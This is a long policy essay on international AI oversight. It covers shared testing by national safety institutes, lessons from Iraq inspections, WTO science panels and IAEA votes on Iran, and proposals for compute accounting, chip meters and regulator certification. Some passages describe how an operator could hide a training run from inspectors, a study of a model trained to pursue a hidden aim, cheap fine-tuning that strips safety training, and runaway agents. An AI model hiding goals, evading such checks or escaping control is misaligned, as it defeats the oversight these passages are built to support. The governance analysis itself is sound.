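| AI safety network in South-East Asia | Leaders agreed in 2025 to establish it | Regional cooperation, if governments staff it |
| British and Canadian staff exchanges | Under exploration | Nothing directly |
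| Global Fund on AI | Proposed, with a target of $3 billion | Possibly training, data and computing |

Inspect is probably the most widely shared of these. Several other national institutes, including the American one, already use it (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). A new institute can therefore start with the same software as the best-funded one, and other institutes can repeat its tests.

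The EU shows that regional pooling can work when members pay for a common office and give it powers. Malta does not need its own team to test frontier models, because the EU's AI Office can demand documents from developers on behalf of the whole bloc. Few other regions have a market that developers would be as reluctant to lose. Countries can share staff more easily than regulatory power, and small Pacific states already share aviation inspectors through an office in Vanuatu.

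Secondments, in which an official works abroad for a fixed time and then returns, could suit AI evaluation well because much of the skill comes from practice. In October 2026 Britain and Canada, which both already have evaluators, said they would explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). For nuclear safeguards, Mayhew recommends temporary posts at the IAEA for people from countries that lack capacity, provided they return home afterwards. An AI equivalent would bring an engineer from Ghana or Bolivia to London or Singapore.

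Guterres has called for a Global Fund on AI to build basic capacity in developing countries. Its $3 billion target is the largest of the sums, but also the least certain. If the fund reached that target and divided the money equally among the 118 countries in UNCTAD's count, each would receive a single payment of about $25 million. That is less than four months of the British institute's budget, and it would have to cover schools, data and computers as well as safety testing. The fund could pay for a good regional institute, or for small teams in many countries, but not for an institute like Britain's in each of the 118.

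### Should a country depend on a lender?

The main argument for borrowing is that experts are scarce. Suppose a thorough evaluation of one model takes 400 days of specialists' work. If fifty countries each did their own, they would use 20,000 days. If one institute did it and each country spent 20 days checking how well the results applied locally, the total would be 1,400. The 18,600 days saved could go to models or dangers that nobody has examined. Fewer people would also need access to developers' most sensitive systems.

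But all fifty countries would then share the lender's mistakes. If the institute misses one danger in ten, so does every country that relies on it. If a second institute had the same record and its mistakes were independent of the first's, both would miss only one danger in a hundred. Their mistakes would not be independent if both institutes used the same test data from the developer or the same faulty method.

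The lender may also not have tested what matters most to the borrower, such as how a model behaves in the borrower's languages. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on the same office-style tasks in English and ten other languages. Their success rates were 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower outside English, and larger models did not close the gap. The study measured competence, not safety, and most of its tasks were machine-translated. For safety, even a small difference can matter. If a model refused 95% of dangerous requests in English but only 85% in Kiswahili, a Kenyan official relying on the English result would expect 5% to get through, when the share in Kiswahili was three times as high.

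Local people can fill this kind of gap fairly cheaply. The mobile operators' association GSMA and Zindi, a data-science platform, invited people across Africa to make AI models misbehave in eight African languages. Participants made more than 42,000 attempts, which the organisers narrowed to 4,216 validated tests, according to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* shows that a third are in Swahili. The tests are public, so a ministry can run them on any model it can query. Developers can also train their models on them, so somebody will have to keep writing new ones.

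The most serious objection to dependence is that the lender can lose access or withdraw it. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. That concern is reasonable for models that can find weaknesses in software, but Britain also has systems to secure.

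The administration reversed the request in October, according to a British newspaper report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). During the 17-day interruption, Britain had the staff, money and software, and lacked only the models. It had no legal power to demand them, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. Any country that planned to rely on Britain's evaluation would also have lost it, despite having no part in the dispute.

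Borrowing directly from the United States would avoid that risk but raise another. NIST (2026), the American institute's parent agency, announced that the institute will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Every government agency does this to some extent, but it means that a borrower should give more weight to an American warning about an American model than to an American reassurance.

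A small country could reduce its dependence without trying to match Britain. It could ask institutes in at least two countries with different interests for their evaluations, including the test methods as well as the verdicts. Two or three well-paid specialists could rerun a sample of the tests on the released model and add local ones. If their results differed from a lender's, the ministry could ask the lender about the specific difference. If a lender stopped sharing, the country would still have the tests it had already received, but could run them only after a model's release.

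## Who decides when experts or powerful members disagree?

If a government asks two foreign institutes to evaluate a hazard so that it does not depend on either one, it may get contradictory answers. Several members of the UN Security Council were in a similar position in early 2003. The United States told them that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, while the IAEA's inspectors said they had found no sign of this. Chile and Guinea, for example, could not test either claim themselves, but each had a vote on whether to authorise a war.

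### The tubes and the forged contract

The American case rested mainly on aluminium tubes. In 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength tubes, and obtained samples from an intercepted shipment. The CIA believed Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, but Iraq said they were for rockets. In October 2002 most agencies sided with the CIA and called the tubes "compelling evidence" of a revived programme, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a later American inquiry into the mistake.

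The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear specialists, disagreed that the tubes were for centrifuges. Centrifuges made from them would work so poorly that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year. The department thought a country was highly unlikely to choose this route. The State Department's intelligence bureau also thought the tubes were for rockets.

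An outsider could not have settled the question by trusting the recognised specialists on each point. The Energy Department was right about centrifuges, but the army centre that served as the national authority on conventional weapons wrongly judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Anyone with both sets of measurements could have seen the match.

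Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. The IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* describes how they tested the claim that Iraq wanted tubes for centrifuges. They collected design drawings, purchase records and committee minutes, interviewed Iraqi staff, and brought in people with experience of manufacturing centrifuges. The records showed that Iraq had asked for very precise tubes, which had looked suspicious, because committees kept changing the specifications while trying to fix a faulty copy of a foreign rocket. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way.

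The other claim was that Iraq had agreed to buy uranium from Niger. In February 2003, the United States gave the IAEA documents about the supposed deal and warned that it had doubts about them. Inspectors compared the papers with genuine letters from Niger's government and found false signatures and wrong titles. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA had been able to get copies since October but had not checked their authenticity before President George W. Bush told Americans in January that Iraq had sought African uranium. In *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger*, a memo of 11 March, the CIA accepted the IAEA's finding. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) added that the forgery did not prove Iraq had never tried to import uranium.

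### How the undecided members used the findings

On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that 218 inspections at 141 sites had produced no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The American secretary of state, Colin Powell, replied that in 1991 the Agency had been days away from concluding that Iraq had no nuclear programme (United Nations, 2003). A poor track record is a fair reason to doubt an expert, but American intelligence had also underestimated Iraq before the 1991 war, so the same argument counted against Powell's own sources.

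Two honest governments could still have read ElBaradei's report differently. Suppose that a round of inspections had a 70% chance of finding a revived programme if one existed. A delegate who initially put the chance of a programme at 50% would lower it to 23% after a round that found nothing. A delegate who started at 90% would lower it only to 73%. After three independent rounds that found nothing, their estimates would be about 3% and 20%. More inspections would have brought their estimates closer together, unless one of them believed that Iraq could hide anything. Some American analysts came close to that view. They treated Iraq's explanation of the tubes as a cover story, so they took evidence that the tubes were for rockets as a sign of deception.

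Britain's ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, admitted to the Council in February that he was making claims the inspectors could not confirm. He said members "had to choose whom they believed", according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, 1 February to 7 March 2003*. A resolution needed nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the United States and Britain had to win over five of six undecided members: Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan.

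These governments did not treat the IAEA's findings as proof of Iraq's innocence. A separate UN team under Hans Blix was investigating chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and it still had many unanswered questions. Chile and Angola said that Iraq's cooperation was insufficient. But Blix reported that cooperation was improving and that the remaining work would take months, not years. Most of the six wanted inspections to continue for a limited time. Pakistan's ambassador argued that delay would do much less harm than war, a judgment he could make without an intelligence service.

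The six then drafted a compromise that gave Iraq three more weeks. Vogler, in *Small-country power*, relays an account by Heraldo Muñoz, then an adviser to Chile's president. On 14 March the American ambassador telephoned the Mexican delegation during a meeting of the six and said that the White House would consider the proposal a "hostile act". The group broke up. Chile published the plan anyway, and the White House rejected it 21 minutes later. The United States and Britain gave up on a vote and invaded on 20 March.

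Better evidence from the inspectors could hardly have prevented this. Vogler also describes a memo, disclosed by the lawyer Philippe Sands, indicating that Bush had decided by 31 January to go to war whether or not inspectors found weapons. The Iraq Inquiry, an official British investigation, concluded that most Council members could not be convinced without a major new violation or an adverse report from the inspectors. It judged that Britain had undermined the Council's authority by acting without a majority.

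After the invasion, American-led investigators found that Iraq had not tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991 and that the tubes were best explained as rocket parts. The undecided members had judged the evidence better than the United States, which had the largest intelligence service. One success does not show that trusting inspectors is always safe, since members who did so in early 1991 would have been badly wrong. Relying on the inspectors did allow small states to deny the war the Council's approval, though they could not stop it.

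### How trade panels review scientific evidence

At the World Trade Organization (WTO), people without scientific training have to rule on scientific evidence. Under its agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, each member may choose how much protection it wants but must base its measures on a risk assessment. If the evidence is insufficient, a member may act provisionally while it looks for more. When another member complains, a panel, usually of three people, hears the case. Most panelists are trade officials or lawyers.

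Europe has banned beef from cattle treated with certain growth hormones since the 1980s, partly over fears that they cause cancer. The United States and Canada challenged the ban in 1996 and won. In 1998 the Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, noted that Europe's studies showed a general cancer risk from hormones but had not examined the risk from residues in treated meat, a gap that a lawyer can recognise without expertise in cancer biology.

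The United States and Canada then imposed extra tariffs on European goods. Europe commissioned more research and in 2003 made the ban permanent for one hormone and provisional for five others. The U.S. Trade Representative's *U.S. Oral Statement* (2008) described this as the same ban in new packaging. Europe asked a panel to rule that the tariffs should end.

A panel typically asks international scientific bodies and the parties to suggest scientific advisers, and the parties can object to candidates. The panel sends the chosen scientists written questions. The parties comment on the answers and can question the scientists at a hearing, so each government's own specialists can point out mistakes that the panel would miss.

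In this case, two of the panel's advisers had helped an international committee evaluate the same hormones. The committee had found the hormones safe when used properly, and Europe disputed its work. In October 2008 the Appellate Body ruled that the panel should not have appointed those two advisers, because they would be judging criticism of their own assessments. Both were well qualified, and the rule can be awkward because the people who know most about a narrow subject have often already taken a position on it. A panel can let one of the parties call such experts as witnesses while it takes its own advice from others.

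According to Europe's summary of the Appellate Body's ruling, given in a meeting reported by the WTO (2008), a panel should assess whether coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence support the risk assessment, not determine which science is best. The evidence may come from a minority of scientists if they are qualified and use sound methods. The panel must also check that the results justify the measure. For example, a study showing harm only at enormous doses would be a weak basis for banning trace amounts. *Administrative Law Tools and the Mood of the Appellate Body Decision* (2008), a legal commentary, compares this approach to how American courts review an agency's factual findings.

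A World Trade Organization panel can evaluate a risk indirectly, by judging how a government reached its conclusion without repeating the research. One panel did this in a dispute over genetically modified crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained that Europe had stopped approving new crops in October 1998 and that six European countries had banned some that were already approved. In 2006 the panel ruled against Europe without deciding whether the crops were safe. Europe's own scientific committees had reviewed the evidence behind the national bans and had not changed their favourable opinions, so the six governments could not show that there was too little evidence to assess the risk.

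The three complainants had not joined the Cartagena Protocol, so the panel did not consider itself bound to apply the Protocol's rules on precaution. Under WTO rules, the six governments also could not have defended their bans by citing voters' distrust of modified food, so they had a strong reason to present a largely political choice as a scientific one. The panel had to review the science they offered.

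The test is much better at detecting bad reasoning than bad data. A panel might accept a well-argued assessment based on a forged study unless the other side exposed the forgery. It could also accept two contradictory assessments in different cases. Such contradictions are tolerable when each government regulates its own food, but not when an inspectorate has to say whether a particular country is hiding uranium.

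Countries with few scientists are at a disadvantage too, because they need a risk assessment to defend a ban. They can use one done elsewhere, or adopt an international standard, which the WTO presumes to be lawful. But politics can affect those standards. In 1995 the international food standards commission approved limits for several of the disputed hormones by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. A delegate who heard only that a standard existed would not have known how divided the commission's members were.

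A careful ruling may also fail to end a dispute. In 2008 the Appellate Body found the panel's analysis too flawed to settle whether Europe's new ban was lawful, so the ban and the tariffs both stayed. In 2009 Europe agreed to admit more hormone-free beef in exchange for a reduction in American tariffs. The Appellate Body stopped functioning in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new members.

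### Four votes on Iran

In 2025 and 2026 the IAEA's Board of Governors voted four times on Iran. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the resolutions.

| Date | For | Against | Abstained | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Found that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Urged Iran to cooperate and account for its enriched uranium |
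| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Regretted that Iran had not remedied the breach |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

The first decision concerned Iran's failure to explain nuclear material at undeclared locations. The later ones dealt mainly with the uranium that inspectors could no longer verify after the bombing. In its June 2026 resolution, the IAEA Board stated that the Agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". This was not a finding that Iran was building a bomb, and the secretariat did not report that Iran had diverted the uranium to a weapon.

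Alliances explain much of the opposition. Russia and China voted against all four resolutions. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Burkina Faso joined them in June 2025 and Niger in November. The Board had last reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, by 27 votes to 3, with Russia and China in favour. Iran had enriched hardly any uranium by then, and its stockpile was far larger in 2025. If Russia and China had voted only on the nuclear evidence, they should have been at least as willing to report Iran in 2026 as they were in 2006.

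Their defenders can reply that the attacks changed the situation, since the United States had bombed the sites it now wanted the IAEA to inspect. Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter, the Arms Control Association reported. But the three countries did not show that inspectors had verified the missing uranium. The dispute was mostly about who had caused the problem and what the Board should do about it.

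The same 35 governments sat on the Board for the last three votes, because its membership changes only after the General Conference each September. Over those ten months, votes in favour rose from 19 to 23 and abstentions fell from 12 to 8. The period without verification kept growing, which gave undecided governments a stronger reason to act. American pressure could also have changed some votes, and the totals don't show how much each mattered. Most plausibly, alliances determined the votes of the strongest supporters and opponents, while the evidence persuaded some of the others.

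A fair test would also include how Western governments treat their allies. After South Korea admitted in 2004 that it had conducted secret nuclear experiments, the Board expressed serious concern but did not report the country to the Security Council. This does not prove a double standard, because South Korea had cooperated and the quantities were small. It would be more troubling if the same governments did nothing when an ally refused access to a large stock of enriched uranium.

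The Board's September referral may achieve little because Russia and China can veto any action by the Security Council. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* described concrete measures as unlikely for this reason.

### Can findings bind a state that cannot assess them?

The best argument for deferring to experts is that small states would be worse off without them. If every government had to rely on its own evidence, the countries with the most satellites and spies would decide what everyone believed. In 2003, independent inspectors gave Chile a reason to refuse the United States without having to trust Iraq. Governments also consent to defer when they join a treaty that provides for inspections. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argued in 2006 that an international institution can be legitimate without being fully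 democratic. In their view, it should do better than the feasible alternatives, follow its own rules, and give outsiders enough information to challenge it.

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued for political control because specialists may know more about how to achieve a goal but have no special authority to decide which risks are worth running. He thought the people who will live with the consequences should decide that through governments they can remove. A government's consent to a treaty also only partly justifies deferring to the treaty's experts, since the government may have joined decades before inspectors adopted their present methods, or joined because it could not afford to lose trade with the other members.

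Both arguments are sound if experts establish facts and governments decide what to do. But a finding often includes a political choice about how much doubt to accept. Powell told the Council that Iraq must not shift the burden of proof onto the inspectors. ElBaradei reported that the inspectors had found no evidence of a programme. A delegate could accept everything both men said about the tubes and still not know whether uncertainty should count against Iraq, which is a question no scientist can answer.

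Members should settle the burden and standard of proof before any accusation, when they do not yet know whether an ally or a rival will benefit. Experts can then report whether the evidence meets the standard. A state that helped set the standard can fairly be bound by the result, even if it cannot follow every measurement. The case for binding it to a punishment is weaker, because members must weigh the harm to its people and the risk of war as well as the breach.

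Deferring to inspectors is much easier to defend when they publish their reasons. When the IAEA concluded that the Niger documents were false, it explained how it had compared them with real ones, and officials could use a calendar to confirm that one date was impossible. Secret intelligence is harder to publish because doing so may endanger the source. A government that asks others to act on secret intelligence should at least let the inspectors test it, and should expect others to give less weight to anything it withholds.

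Members also need to hear when the experts disagree. When senior American officials first spoke publicly about the tubes in September 2002, they sounded as if nobody disagreed, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003). If they had presented the Energy Department's objections, foreign governments would have known what to ask the inspectors. The dissenters may not have been entirely candid either. The Energy Department agreed, citing other evidence, that Iraq was reviving its programme, and one of its analysts later conceded that the department had not wanted to contradict that view before the war. Recording each specialist's judgement before their superiors negotiate a common position would make pressure to agree easier to detect.

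A rule against conflicts of interest should cover these pressures as well as money. Even without a financial stake, the hormone panel's two advisers would have found it hard to judge criticism of their own work. An inspector may also favour a former employer, without being bribed, because that government might hire them again. But if a body excludes everyone with a connection to the subject, it may be left with people who do not understand it. Disclosure is enough for many connections, but people should not judge their own earlier findings.

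The accused state also needs a chance to answer, and someone has to test its answer. Iraq's explanation of the tubes was correct, but it would have persuaded few people without the drawings and purchase records. Iran has told the Board that inspectors cannot safely enter the bombed sites. It could support that claim by letting independent engineers examine the entrances.

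## What would an international AI regulator need in order to work?

The IAEA could test Iraq's explanation of the aluminium tubes because Iraq had to let its inspectors in. No international body has the right to enter an AI company's offices or data centres. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards for AI and "enable verification" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They did not explain how verification would work. Researchers have suggested an inspectorate like the IAEA, monitoring of the computers that train AI, certification of national regulators, and shared testing by national institutes. These proposals differ in who would hold the evidence and how much of it others could check.

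### An inspectorate for AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of national regulation. A developer would declare any training run above an agreed size to its government beforehand and submit a risk assessment. Auditors would compare the declaration with the data centre's usage reports, and could eventually inspect the building. Independent evaluators would test the trained model, and the government would decide whether the developer could release it. The agency would check that governments were applying the common rules. A country that failed to comply could not import the most advanced chips.

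The developer would hold nearly all the evidence at first, and would have to know its own systems well enough to declare them accurately. Companies sometimes don't know their systems that well, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The agency would need data-centre engineers and people who can test models, most of whom now work for developers or a few national institutes. Delegates would need much less technical expertise, but they would have to know what the size limit was meant to catch, how often the tests missed a dangerous ability, and whether the company or the inspectors had chosen the tests.

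### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

Belfield's plan depends on frontier AI needing a great deal of equipment. A large training run uses tens of thousands of advanced chips. Many steps in making these chips are each done by only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. An inspectorate could register every chip at the factory and later check a sample. If 1,000 of a data centre's 100,000 chips had disappeared, looking for 300 registered chips chosen at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

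Inspectors could also draw up a rough balance, as they do for plutonium:

computation unaccounted for = chips × speed × time − declared use.

Suppose each of the 100,000 chips performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold Belfield uses, would take about 29 days. In a year the data centre could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ calculations, so an operator who disguised 8% of its work as something else could hide an entire run. Chips often stand idle for repairs, so a gap of that size might not look suspicious.

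This resembles the problem at a large reprocessing plant, except that 25 kg of uranium-235 will be as dangerous in 2050 as it is today, whereas developers keep learning to do more with the same computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued, matching the performance of today's run of 10²⁶ calculations would take only about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years. The agency would have to keep lowering its threshold to catch smaller runs, which more companies could afford.

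Model weights also differ from plutonium in that a thief can copy them and leave the original file and every chip in place. No count would reveal the theft, whereas stealing plutonium leaves less in the store.

Most importantly, counting chips does not show what a model can do. Two companies could use the same number of chips for the same number of days, one to train a model that predicts the weather and the other to train one that breaks into computers. An inspector who counted chips at OpenAI in July would probably have found nothing wrong, just as IAEA inspectors found Iraq's declared uranium in place at Tuwaitha. Chip counts can reveal a hidden training run, which helps close an access gap, but they do almost nothing to close the knowledge gap over whether the resulting model is safe.

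*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is general-purpose and hard to detect, and that private companies lead its development. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. This is a good reason to study the IAEA but a weak one for modelling an AI regulator on it.

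An inspectorate could also check how companies behave. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that auditors can verify. For example, a rule might require a company to cut off internet access during hacking tests and stop a test after a security alert. Auditors could use network settings and logs to check that the company did both, without predicting what the model would do. Compliance would not prove that the model was safe, but such a rule might well have prevented the July attack.

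### Which checks would work today?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of using hardware to monitor AI, verify claims about it or enforce limits. Checks that a cooperative company could accept now are generally rated higher, while the checks that a treaty between rivals would need most are the least developed.

| Check | Readiness | What it can show | What it may expose |
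|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and hardware records | Ready, but only one provider at a time | How many chips a customer used and for how long | A customer's plans and spending |
| Electricity use and infrared images | Ready for finding large sites | That a big data centre exists and is busy | Its location and scale |
| Software that recognises AI training | Ready where the operator cooperates | Whether a job looks like training | Patterns of use |
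| Identity checks on cloud customers | Needs engineering and coordination | Who is renting the chips | Customers' owners and purposes |
| Meters inside chips | Needs research and new chips | How much computation a chip has done | Depends on the design |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Needs research | Whether a run followed declared rules | Ideally, nothing else |

Even the checks that are ready have large gaps. One program for recognising training was right 95% of the time across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested such programs against an operator who is trying to fool them. A regulator cannot use electricity consumption to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and can detect giant projects this way much more easily than modest ones. Training the open model BLOOM drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, while Belfield describes a possible data centre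 for 2030 that would draw 5 gigawatts, more than 30,000 times as much.

Meters inside chips could cover private data centres that don't rent out their chips. In one design, thousands of small security blocks on a chip would each hold an allowance that shrank as the chip worked. When the allowances ran out, the chip would need a new licence to continue. The blocks would take up less than 1% of a chip like Nvidia's H100. Existing chips already count some of their operations, but engineers built those counters to find faults, and an owner might be able to tamper with them. Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, because no chip could withstand every attack by a state.

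Developing such meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years, and getting enough new chips into use would take another four years. If the work started now, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then more countries may be making advanced chips, which would make it harder to build meters into every chip.

Inspections can also expose secrets. An inspector with a model's weights has the product itself, whereas weighing uranium does not teach an inspector how to build a bomb. Some checks reveal less. Belfield describes an auditor who sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor doesn't learn what it is computing. A stronger check could run an agreed test inside a sealed part of the chip and release only the score, but both sides would have to trust the chip. China would have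 good reason to worry about an American-designed chip, especially one that stopped working without a licence from abroad.

### Certifying governments instead of companies

*International governance of civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposed leaving inspections of companies to national regulators. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards for how countries oversee AI, audit each country's laws and regulator, and certify the countries that met the standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

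The developer's evidence would stay with its own government, so fewer foreigners would see commercial secrets. The organisation's staff would need to know how to audit a national regulator, as ICAO has done in aviation for decades. Other members would need to know only whether a country had passed. But a careful delegate would also ask whether the auditors had watched the regulator examine a real model, because a certificate alone would not protect members from a mistake like the FAA's over the Boeing 737 MAX.

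Trade penalties can influence governments. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publicly lists countries with weak controls. In 2021 Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated that being put on its "grey list" reduced a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. A similar list for AI could penalize a poor country that had done nothing dangerous but lacked the staff to pass an audit. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) recommends helping countries meet the standards, partly because future rules may limit access to AI in countries with inadequate oversight.

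The import ban would be hard to apply. A customs officer cannot tell by inspecting a shirt whether a factory used AI to design it, so the rule would depend on exporters' own paperwork. A ban limited to AI services and chips would be much easier to enforce. Auditors would also struggle with military AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence because many defence rules are unpublished, and outsiders cannot tell whether an unpublished rule exists.

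A more serious problem is that the penalty would work best against the countries that matter least to frontier AI. In September, President Trump hosted technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code on AI safety, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). A strict auditor might well refuse to certify a country that relied on such a code. The other members would then have to give up American AI and perhaps American chips, which few of them would do. Supporters can reply that American companies also want foreign customers. If the European Union and several other large markets jointly required certificates, the companies might ask Washington for rules strict enough for the United States to be certified.

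### Shared testing by national institutes

The existing network of AI institutes could do some of a regulator's work without a treaty. Its members would agree on a test, the institute in the developer's country would run it on an unreleased model, and a second institute would repeat part of it. Both would send the results to every member. The developer would have to give only one or two institutes access to the model, and could require them to test it on its own premises.

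The institutes would need a legal right of access to models, because Britain's 17 days without new American models showed how easily a voluntary arrangement can fail. They would also need to confirm that the company released the model they had tested. They could compute a hash of the model's weights, a short code that would change if the company altered the weights. Somebody would still have to check the hash on the computers that serve customers, and a match would show nothing about the tools or instructions that the company had added around the model.

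Members without evaluators would need to know how good the institutes were, and could find out by asking each one to examine a model with a planted fault. In 2025 a team led by Samuel Marks at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four groups to discover it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed could only query the model, without seeing its weights or training data. Four attempts are far too few to estimate a detection rate reliably, so members would have to ask for many more tests.

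Governments could start on this proposal sooner than on the other three. But an institute that finds a dangerous model can only warn people about it, unless some government has the power to stop the model's release.

### Disagreement about the risk

Governments may not want a regulator if they do not believe in the danger. CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) reported that Guterres warned about AI in September after Trump played down the risk. Industry leaders are also divided. The Express Tribune notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slower development, while those of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed.

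Proponents can answer that governments can agree to look for signs of a disaster without agreeing on how likely one is. The recent report by Qiao and colleagues, whose contributors included staff of Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, described the conditions that could trigger an AI catastrophe as insufficiently understood. It still recommended testing for dangerous abilities before release, with thresholds fixed in advance. This is a convincing argument for shared tests but a weaker one for penalties, because a government that doubts the danger is unlikely to stop a profitable model because of a bad test score.

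### Rivalry between the United States and China

In 1946 the United States proposed, in the Baruch Plan, that an international body should control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. According to research cited by Hatz, it did so because it feared the plan would lock in American dominance. The same research attributes the later success of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to the superpowers' shared interest in keeping other states from getting the bomb.

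An agreement that made chips a reward for good behaviour could easily look like another Baruch Plan. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by a mainly Chinese group of contributors, criticised export controls as zero-sum thinking and called for a system centred on the UN. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. A regulator that included neither the United States nor China would have little to inspect, since the two have most of the world's AI computing power.

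Optimists point out that the United States and the Soviet Union both joined the IAEA when it was founded, during the Cold War. Neither the United States nor China wants terrorists to have a model that can design a pathogen, or runaway agents to attack its power grid. This common interest supports some kinds of cooperation better than others. According to a study of nuclear safety that Hatz reviews, sharing the more complex technologies took a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. The United States and China could probably agree to warn each other about escaped agents long before either let the other test its best model.

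### Capture by companies

On 23 September, the heads of major AI companies asked the UN to regulate their technology, according to an Associated Press story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026). They may well have been sincere, but a large company can afford inspections that would ruin a small competitor, and it can lend experts to the people writing the rules. A regulator that got its staff, tests and evidence from the same few companies would be like the agency in McCarty's model, which learned only what the firm let it see.

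The regulator's best protection is independent evidence, such as a cloud company's records, which can contradict a developer's declaration as long as the developer does not own the cloud company. Developers that have paid to comply also have a reason to report competitors that have not. If members funded salaries high enough to attract people from universities and national institutes, the regulator could bar staff from assessing their recent employers.

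### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no inspector can recall them. Users can also change a model cheaply. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a commercial model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The model was closed, but customers could adjust it, so banning downloads would not have prevented this. Such changes use far too little computation to cross any threshold.

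Gomes argues that restricting open models pushes users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised services, and that safeguards built into chips would work better. American prosecutors dismantled one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips, or some 5,300 chips at about $30,000 each. At the speed in the earlier example, that many chips would need about 18 months for a training run of 10²⁶ calculations. Smugglers on this scale would struggle to build a frontier model secretly, but they would have more than enough chips to modify and run one published by someone else. Gomes acknowledges that safeguards in new chips would not affect those already sold.

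A regulator therefore has to act before publication. Belfield proposes that it concentrate on the few companies that can afford the largest training runs and test their models before release. This would delay the spread of the most dangerous abilities, but better methods will eventually let smaller developers produce them too, so a country also has to repair its software and prepare for attacks.

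### Can a treaty keep up?

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA came into being in July 1957. Ansari cites an estimate that the computation used to train frontier AI doubles about every six months. At that rate, training computation would grow 128-fold in the time governments took to create the IAEA. A treaty with a fixed computation threshold could be out of date before it came into force.

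Governments can make an AI regulator's rules easier to update by putting its powers in the treaty and numerical limits in an annex. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries can speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers. The change binds every party without a new round of ratification. An AI treaty could let members revise thresholds and tests in the same way. A government with no evaluators would then be agreeing in advance that others might tighten a rule it could not assess. That government would be wise to ask that each change come with published reasons and expire on a set date unless members renew it.

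### What governments called for in November 2026

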